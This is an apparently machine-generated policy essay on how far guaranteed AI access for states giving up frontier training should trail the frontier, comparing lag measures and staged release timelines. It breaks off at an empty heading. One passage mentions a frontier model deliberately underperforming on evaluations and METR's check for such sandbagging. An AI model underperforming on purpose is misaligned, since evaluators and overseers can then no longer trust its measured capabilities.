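# How far guaranteed AI access should trail the frontier

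## What is guaranteed access, and why would it trail the frontier?

Guaranteed access to artificial intelligence is an arrangement that lets a state use advanced AI models built by a company or government elsewhere, under a binding promise that the supply will continue. In the version discussed here, the state agrees in return not to train the most advanced kind of model itself. (Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.) The party that provides the model is the supplier, and the state that receives the promise is the recipient.

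How much a recipient gives up depends on which state it is. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) put the cost of a leading training run at $10 million to $100 million, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. Most governments could never pay that, so they would be giving up an option they were unlikely to use. A few states would give up more. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) reported that frontier development was mainly in the United States and China in January 2025, and that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. States in that position would be giving up an option they might use, so they have the most reason to ask exactly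 what they would get in return.

The usual model for the trade is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return gained a recognised claim on peaceful nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes loose inspiration from that exchange. Dennis and colleagues point out that it also left a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has grown more contentious.

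A closer precedent for the "guaranteed" part is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a state can buy from if its ordinary supply fails. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions it as a model. Stored uranium remains useful, but AI models age quickly: the paper remarks that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A guarantee of AI access, unlike one of fuel, therefore means little unless it specifies how recent the model has to be.

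### Three frontiers and two kinds of lag

"The frontier" can refer to several models. The internal frontier is the most capable model a developer has, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that ordinary customers can use, in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The open-weight frontier is the most capable model whose parameters anyone can download and run.

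Models differ in how much control their developers keep, as well as in capability. A developer that serves a model through an app or an API keeps the weights and can cut a customer off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Public access has also never quite included everyone. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela.

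An agreement must specify a reference frontier, the frontier from which lag is measured, and can then set a maximum lag, a minimum lag, or both. A maximum lag is the furthest the recipient's access may fall behind that frontier. It protects the recipient, because without it a supplier could meet its obligation by running a five-year-old model indefinitely. A minimum lag is the shortest delay, or the smallest gap in ability, that the supplier insists on before sharing a model. It protects the supplier from having to hand over its newest system on the day it is finished.

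Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty sets a minimum lag of three months and a maximum of nine, counted from public release. A model that goes on sale on 1 January must reach the recipient between 1 April and 1 October. If the lag were counted from the internal frontier instead, the nine months might run out before the model went on sale. If the supplier insists on at least twelve months and the recipient will accept no more than nine, they cannot reach an agreement.

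### Why suppliers want a gap

The most obvious reason for a supplier to hold something back is that general-purpose models have military and criminal uses as well as civilian ones. Dennis and colleagues worry about intrusive surveillance, cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they acknowledge that people dispute how likely these are. O'Keefe adds that a badly designed bargain could let a recipient defect and still keep the shared chips and model weights. A lag limits that loss because what the defector keeps is already behind the frontier. It does less against misuse, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen this year can still do so next year, unless somebody has used the interval to prepare.

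The need for time to prepare is a separate motive for delaying access. O'Keefe describes an emerging consensus that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them. Ho and colleagues suggest that experts with advanced systems could get a head start on the threats that other systems will soon pose, and could repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. This argument supports a delay only for as long as the testing and repairs take.

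The commercial motive for a delay is less clear. Dennis and colleagues expect AI companies to resist sharing their most capable systems when exclusive use gives them a competitive advantage. But these companies also earn money by selling access, and both they and their governments want to win more of the emerging markets than their rivals. A company that already sells its best model to the public has no obvious commercial reason to make a foreign government wait six months for it. The motive is probably stronger for a government that wants its own industries to have the newest tools before foreign competitors do, or for a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

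Trailing the frontier also gives the supplier leverage, because a supplier that always has a better model in reserve has something to offer or withhold next year. American policy institutes have been fairly open about seeking this kind of leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) urged Washington to support access to useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own, while making sure that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not overtake the American lead in computing. This is much the same logic as the access bargain, without a treaty. But a recipient will not make concessions for a model that is too old.

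### Why recipients want it short

A recipient would first compare guaranteed access with what it could get anyway. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the main objections to benefit-sharing schemes, because at the start of 2025 most of the world could already use freely downloadable (open-weight) models near the frontier. A guarantee that allows a longer lag than that of open-weight models offers no extra capability. It might still offer other benefits, such as computing power to run the model, a lower price or technical help, but a state would be unlikely to close a national programme for those.

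A model's age also matters because rivals have newer ones. A country's exporters compete with firms based in the supplier's country, and its banks and power grids face attackers who may have better tools than its defenders. Dennis and colleagues are especially concerned about low- and middle-income countries, whose advantage in labour-intensive work could erode as AI does more of it. If they are behind, these countries could lose existing income as well as miss new growth.

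*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. A lag is one way to keep guaranteed access on the benefit-sharing side. But the essay also suggests that a state asked to sacrifice something as significant as its own advanced AI programme may want power as well as benefits. If so, the lag that makes the deal safe for the provider could make it inadequate for the states whose restraint is worth securing.

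The recipient also has to believe the promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which plans around shared AI and then loses it could end up more vulnerable than if it had never joined, and that a supplier could exploit this dependence by threatening to revoke access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises a harder case, in which the leading developer gets so far ahead that it can break any commitment without consequences. A short lag only partly protects against either danger. It keeps the recipient close to the frontier while the supplier cooperates, but the supplier can switch off an API at any time. The United States suspended foreign access in June 2026.

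Short lags have a downside for everyone if they encourage racing. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing technology narrows the gap enough to tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. So even a supplier with no wish to dominate might hesitate to share its latest AI model with a state that could resume its own programme.

### What the proposals promise

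Most people who have designed such bargains have not proposed a figure for the lag, even though much depends on it.

Ho and colleagues sketch a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them. They suggest offering membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They refer to "cutting-edge" AI and don't specify a lag in months, generations or capability. They come near the idea of a lag when discussing a separate project for safety research, noting that some work on the inner mechanisms of models may not need the latest and most sensitive ones.

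O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement. Members could choose among several benefits, including cash, reserved computing capacity and subsidised access to "deployed" frontier models. O'Keefe doesn't specify a lag either, but read literally, "deployed" makes the public frontier the reference point, so recipients would get access to a model when other customers do. They would have no claim to models the developer keeps in-house, however long it keeps them there.

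Belfield's proposal is closer to a queue. He proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies jointly pay for frontier training. He compares this partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, where a partner's tier determines, among other things, when it gets the aircraft. The United States would have first access to the AI and gain the most from it. Allies would use the model through a central API, or licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights under monitoring. He does not say how long allies would wait for the model, but he does describe a lag for hardware. Once the partnership had trained a model and moved on to the next generation of chips, it could sell or transfer the older ones to licensed bodies in member states.

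Dennis and colleagues also give no figure for the lag in months or generations. They consider a different limit, sharing models without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they doubt it because those capabilities could be hard to separate in practice and what remained might not be worth much. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, makes non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars, alongside redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer. Its abstract refers to access "under conditions of safety" and doesn't mention a lag.

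The most restrictive plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, Machine Intelligence Research Institute), would have the United States and China lead a halt that binds everybody, themselves included. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using current AI, and access to infrastructure for permitted uses would help persuade other states to join. Neither the abstract nor the overview of the agreement's components sets a lag between guaranteed access and the frontier. A delay measured in months would lose most of its meaning if the frontier were nearly still. A gap could still persist, because some existing models already exceed the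 limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A state without such a model could not train its equal at that scale and would depend on whoever had one.

Researchers have proposed almost no figures for the AI access a state would receive in this bargain, though they have proposed figures for the training runs it would have to regulate in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties and reports specific thresholds for regulating training runs, from 10^21 FLOP in one proposal to 10^25 in another, along with suggested timetables for revising them.

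*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that one way the United States could share AI and still keep its edge is to offer models one to three generations behind the best American systems. The essay doesn't explain how it arrived at that range, and a "generation" has no fixed length. Belfield expects each new round of chips, cluster and model to take one to two years, so one to three generations could mean anything from one year to six. Two governments could therefore agree on access "two generations behind" while expecting delays that differ by years. The range is even wider when measured in training computation. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, one generation earlier, and 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, two generations earlier.

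## How can the lag be defined and measured?

An agreement can express the lag as a length of time, a difference in test scores, or a ratio between the computing effort behind two models. These measures don't convert neatly into one another because AI doesn't improve at a perfectly steady pace. Two negotiators who agree on the same number can therefore still have different delays in mind.

### Three formulas

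The calendar lag is the easiest to define. If the lag is L, then on any date t the recipient may use the model that was best at the reference frontier on date t − L. Under a six-month lag, on 1 July a recipient may use the model that led on 1 January, however many better ones have appeared since.

A benchmark gap compares two models on the same date. (A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models.) If F(t) is the frontier model's score, R(t) the recipient's, and G the largest gap the agreement allows, the rule is:

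F(t) − R(t) ≤ G

On a chart of benchmark scores over time, the calendar lag is the horizontal distance between the frontier's line and the recipient's, and the benchmark gap is the vertical distance.

Effective compute measures what went into a model instead of how well it performs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines it as the computation used in training multiplied by "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms and model designs. A developer that finds a way to get the same result from half the computation has doubled its effective compute without buying a chip. If X(t) is the frontier model's effective compute, Y(t) the recipient's, and K the largest ratio allowed, the rule is:

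X(t) / Y(t) ≤ K

All three rules set a maximum lag. A supplier that wants a minimum lag can reverse them by offering nothing newer than t − L, or by requiring a gap of at least G or a ratio of at least K.

Converting one measure into another takes a growth rate. If the frontier score rises by s points a year, a lag of L years opens a gap of s × L points. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its conversion needs a logarithm. If it grows at a continuous rate g, today's frontier model has e^(gL) times the effective compute of one that led L years ago. Setting that equal to K and solving for L gives:

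L = ln K / g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is ln 10, or about 2.3. A K of 10 then means a lag of one year, and a K of 3 means a lag of just under six months.

### How researchers build the two main scales

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and can no longer be distinguished by their scores. An access agreement would probably have to outlast any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

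The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams. Enough of them sat more than one exam to show which exams were harder, and a good mark on a hard exam counts for more. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall ability to its expected score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

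1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer estimates all these values together from the whole set of results. For ECI, Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

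An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch intends a ten-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a treaty with a fixed G would rely on this property. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any measure of AI has it. Lewis compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, and argues that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions. If so, a gap of 8 points could represent a larger or smaller difference in ability in 2029 than in 2026, and nobody could tell from the index.

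The other common scale uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. The evaluation nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

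Horizons have grown exponentially, so it makes sense to compare them as ratios. If the horizon doubles every d months and the lag is L months, the recipient's model has a horizon 2^(L/d) times shorter than the frontier's. When Epoch launched ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, an 8-point gap is 1.6 doublings, or about a threefold difference in the length of tasks the models can handle.

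### How long is eight points?

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the frontier from January to May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 ECI points and an average lag of four months. Both figures cover the same models and dates, but the 8-point gap implies a longer lag. Epoch's September 2026 trend estimate is that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). Epoch also notes that 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

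Much of the mismatch comes from how Epoch treats ties. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

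The choice of test changes the measured lag of Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by more than two months. On 28 May 2026, the last day Epoch studied, it was the leading open-weight model in Epoch's scores at 151.6, which was 7.75 points behind the frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.35. Its score was between those of GPT-5 (150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), which took the lead from GPT-5 when it was released on 18 November 2025. On the strict test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore a little over six months behind. If it counts as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, a December model that scored 2.6 points higher, but with no later model, the lag drops to under four months.

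The frontier also moves in jumps, so the trend line is only an average. By Epoch's scores, the top score did not change for more than three months after GPT-5 appeared, and then rose by 3.45 points in a day. On 28 May 2026, a recipient with a right to the best model of six months earlier would have had Gemini 3 Pro, 5.9 points behind the frontier. With a seven-month lag, it would have had GPT-5, 9.35 points behind. The extra month would have widened the gap by about as much as the frontier gains in three months on average.

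A lag can also grow while the recipient's model stays the same. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index to find when a proprietary model had first matched each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Under a 90-day maximum, a supplier that delivered this model on 4 November would have complied that day and been in breach 27 days later. An agreement therefore has to specify whether the limit applies only on delivery or also every day afterwards.

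The two distances can give opposite impressions soon after a large jump at the frontier, when the calendar lag is still short but the gap in ability is already wide. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.2, only 3.4 months behind the first proprietary model to reach its level. In the same snapshot, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index.

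### What acceleration does to a fixed lag

A lag fixed in calendar time leaves a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tests how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning, finds a doubling time of about a year.

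| Doubling time | Estimate | Gap after a six-month lag | Gap after a twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 12 months | *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons* | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

Suppose a state accepted a twelve-month lag when horizons were doubling every seven months. It would have expected the frontier to handle tasks a bit over three times as long as its own model could. At the November 2026 pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag would produce a tenfold gap. Restoring the original gap would require shortening the lag in proportion to the doubling time, to about six months (12 × 3.6 ÷ 7). If the agreement instead fixes a benchmark gap or compute ratio, the lag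 shortens automatically when the frontier moves faster, because the recipient reaches the limit sooner. The supplier then bears the risk of faster progress, since it has to hand over newer models to stay within the limit.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models (those that work through a problem in writing before answering) improving two to three times as fast as others. The exception was an index built from WeirdML. However, the three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers can train for most easily because a computer can check the answers. Lewis suggests that part of the speed-up could be an artefact of measurement, because people design benchmarks around what current models can do.

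*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure works out to almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. The pace could still slow, and a clause written for the fast years would then leave the recipient closer to the frontier than the supplier intended.

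Time horizons are also an uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday work is messier than benchmark tasks, so a tenfold gap in measured horizon may mean much less than a tenfold gap in what a ministry or a bank can get done.

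### Effective compute and its missing growth rate

Raw computation alone would be a poor measure of the lag, because a treaty that counted only chips and hours could treat equally capable models as far apart. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from June 2024, scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with roughly a tenth of the training computation. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 86 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Epoch marks the Grok estimate as speculative. Multiplying computation by algorithmic efficiency is supposed to correct for these differences in efficiency.

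Converting K into months depends on g, the annual growth in effective compute. Its current value is hard to pin down because developers closely guard their algorithmic gains. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a K of 10 equals a lag of about 17 months. If it grows thirtyfold, the same K equals about 8 months.

There is better evidence on how g has changed, at least at one company. According to Cotra, METR's investigators found that capabilities at Anthropic, measured by an internal version of ECI, advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. If index points track the logarithm of effective compute, as Cotra's reasoning implies, then g has about doubled. A K that used to correspond to a twelve-month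 lag would now correspond to about six months, or between four and nine across the range.

Most of the change would be invisible from outside, even to an inspector who counted chips. Effective compute is the product of computation and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose each used to contribute half of that rate. If the total growth rate doubles while computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before. Cotra makes a similar calculation and arrives at two to three times.

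In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That commercial worry is reasonable, but a supplier that shared it would be reluctant to report X(t) honestly to a foreign government. If the supplier left out its latest algorithmic gains, the ratio would look smaller than it is.

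### "One generation behind"

The lag can also be counted in generations, as in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, but this fourth measure is by far the loosest, because companies choose their own version numbers and these bear little relation to progress. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5 scored 150.0, GPT-5.1 149.7, GPT-5.2 153.7, GPT-5.4 156.1 and GPT-5.5 158.2. Being one version behind meant no loss when GPT-5.1 was the latest model, but a loss of four points when GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later. At Anthropic, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 took ten weeks and added more than five points.

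If a generation instead means a whole-number version, the generation before GPT-5.5 is GPT-4. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, more than 32 points lower. A supplier that wanted to preserve its lead could release every improvement as a decimal version and leave the recipient on the previous whole number for years.

The supplier has similar freedom with release dates. Epoch's data lists two dates for OpenAI's o3 model: publication on 20 December 2024 and release through the API on 16 April 2025. A six-month lag would have ended in June 2025 counting from the first date and in October counting from the second. If the lag is counted from public release, a supplier can lengthen the real delay by keeping a finished model in-house.

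### How a supplier can shrink a gap on paper

Under a maximum lag, the supplier wants the gap to look small. It can make the frontier model look weaker or the recipient's model look stronger, and benchmarks allow both.

Continuing to use an old test can understate the lag, because once both models score close to 100%, the gap between them shrinks towards zero, however different they are on harder problems. Time horizons have the same problem, since most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, too short to test the best models of 2026 properly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that early that year METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress from the lower end of that interval to the upper end would take about thirteen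 months, which is longer than most lags anyone would negotiate.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures under different assumptions about human completion times. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The trend is therefore a reasonable basis for converting a lag in months into a ratio between time horizons. A clause promising "a model with a horizon of at least ten hours" would be much easier to dispute, because it depends on an individual estimate.

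New tests fix saturation, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake. But changing the set changes the scores. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by about 9.5 points. By May 2026, Epoch had added results, refitted the index and begun pooling each model's settings into one score, and the lead was 5.3 points, although neither model had changed. If the agreed maximum gap had been 7 points, a recipient with Opus 4.1 would have had a valid complaint under the October scores but not the May ones. The parties could freeze one version of the index when they sign, but its tests would eventually saturate.

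Developers can also train models specifically to score well on the tests. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimise harder for the public ones. Epoch says its own figures may therefore understate the gap. A supplier could similarly train the version it hands over to do well on the treaty's benchmarks, while it does less well at the recipient's work.

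Many current models can use more or less computation for reasoning before they answer, and this effort setting also affects the score. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without reasoning and 142.4 with a large reasoning allowance. The 4.4-point difference is equivalent to nearly four months of progress at the average pace. In the May 2026 data, GPT-5.5 has the same pooled score at every setting, from no reasoning to the maximum. A supplier could therefore deliver the model named in the agreement, cap its reasoning, and still cite the full published score. The clause would have to specify the effort setting as well as the model.

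A frontier model might also deliberately underperform, either because its developer has arranged it or because the model itself holds back. Evaluators already check for the second possibility. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, based partly on an automated review of the model's written reasoning. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, so the check needed the developer's cooperation. A supplier under a maximum lag would have a reason to withhold that cooperation.

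Even an honestly measured overall score hides differences between skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with the four months Epoch had found for general ability. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found in June that the lag on one headline index was shrinking so steadily that a straight-line projection reached zero on 3 December. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure, which used a related index, showed a lag of 93 days. A recipient that mainly wants to defend its power grid would care about the cyber lag, which could far exceed a single overall limit without the supplier breaking the agreement.

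The table sets the four measures side by side, with the supplier's easiest way round each when the agreement sets a maximum lag.

| Measure | What the recipient gets | If progress speeds up | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | The best model from L months ago | The gap in ability widens | Delay the release that starts the clock |
| Benchmark gap | A model within G points of the frontier | The permitted delay shortens | Use saturated tests, or tune the recipient's model to them |
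| Effective compute | A model within a factor K of the frontier | The permitted delay shortens | Leave algorithmic gains out of the report |
| Generation | The previous named version | Depends on how the company numbers its models | Release large improvements as minor updates |

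## How long do new models take to reach the public and foreign users?

A new model usually reaches a developer's own staff first. Some models then go to a government or a few chosen companies, and only afterwards to paying customers at home and abroad. An agreement that counts its lag from public release leaves out this earlier period. Developers rarely publish a date for every stage, so anyone measuring the intervals has to piece them together from announcements, news reports and system cards (technical reports issued with a model).

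### From internal use to general release

Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before the public gets them. Their example was an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025 but kept the mathematics model in-house, and Delaney and Acharya expected it to stay there for months. So even in the month of a major launch, OpenAI had a model that was better at mathematics than any it sold.

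Developers spend some of the time before releasing a model on safety tests and refinement, which a recipient would want anyway. They also have a commercial motive to keep a research tool from their rivals. Delaney and Acharya expected that motive to grow as models got better at research, and thought that some important systems might never go on sale. Their essay gives no measured intervals, though, so "months" could mean two or ten.

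The release dates of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, are better documented. According to its system card, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft to secure critical software. How long the model had existed before 24 February is unknown.

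Ordinary customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, 63 days after the partners got access and 105 days after the staff did. Fable 5 was a newer model, and Anthropic added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, so the public still didn't have everything the partners had. The public's wait for the full set of abilities is therefore at least 105 days. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon nearly doubles in 105 days, so a customer who waits that long is typically using a model that can handle tasks about half as long as the best one inside the company can.

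Foreign organisations waited longer than American ones for Mythos. Anthropic's named launch partners were all based in the United States. On 2 June, 56 days after the launch, Anthropic announced an extension to about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. At the start of July the European Commission was still negotiating for access and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Anthropic did not open a broader programme until 6 October, with three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

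*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces staged release to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps to give people time to study it. In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). RUSI notes that the threshold for including a model is classified. A foreign government therefore can't tell in advance which models will go through this extra stage.

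OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar procedure within the month. OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and promised wider availability in the coming weeks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis that does not name the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't quite optimal. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their partner lists. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

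The table lists the intervals that have both a start and an end date, and those that are still open. It includes OpenAI's o3, the older model whose two release dates made a six-month lag ambiguous.

| Interval | Model | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training to internal use | Claude Mythos Preview | Until 24 February 2026 | Unknown |
| Internal use to first partners | Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
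| First partners to announced foreign expansion | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 2 June 2026 | 56 days |
| First partners to general release of a similar model | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Publication of results to API release | OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024 to 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Government preview to first partners | GPT-5.6 | Until 26 June 2026 | Unknown |
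| First partners to general release | GPT-5.6 | From 26 June 2026 | No date given at launch |

These cases are too few to average, and Anthropic held Mythos back because of its unusually strong hacking skills, but they show how quickly the stages add up. Suppose a supplier keeps a model in-house for 42 days, gives the government its full 30-day preview, and then serves only partners for 63 days. The public gets the model after 135 days. A recipient with a six-month lag counted from public release would get it about ten and a half months after the supplier's own staff did. The total would be a month shorter if the government's preview overlapped with internal testing.

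### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

What people have done with unreleased models is the most direct evidence of how much better they are, which dates alone don't show. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, after producing the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Both examples come from Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones.

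"Far more powerful" is hard to convert into months or index points. Many of these people are worried about the models, and some want training to stop, so they may not be typical of the staff. The proof is firmer evidence, but it comes only from mathematics, where AI has been improving especially fast. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the same models would be equally far ahead at managing hospital records or running a tax office.

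Mills reports that people in both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. In one version, outsiders would still get products built on those models for business, science or mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since staff use it too.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the disclosure, which sets a condition for ending the pause but no date.

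A long pause of this kind would reduce a recipient's lag behind the public frontier without bringing it closer to the internal one. Suppose a recipient is six months behind the public frontier when every developer stops releasing models. After a six-month pause, its lag would be zero, which satisfies any maximum in the access agreement. But the internal frontier would also have advanced by six months, so the recipient would be as far behind it as before.

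### Delaying work and delaying capability

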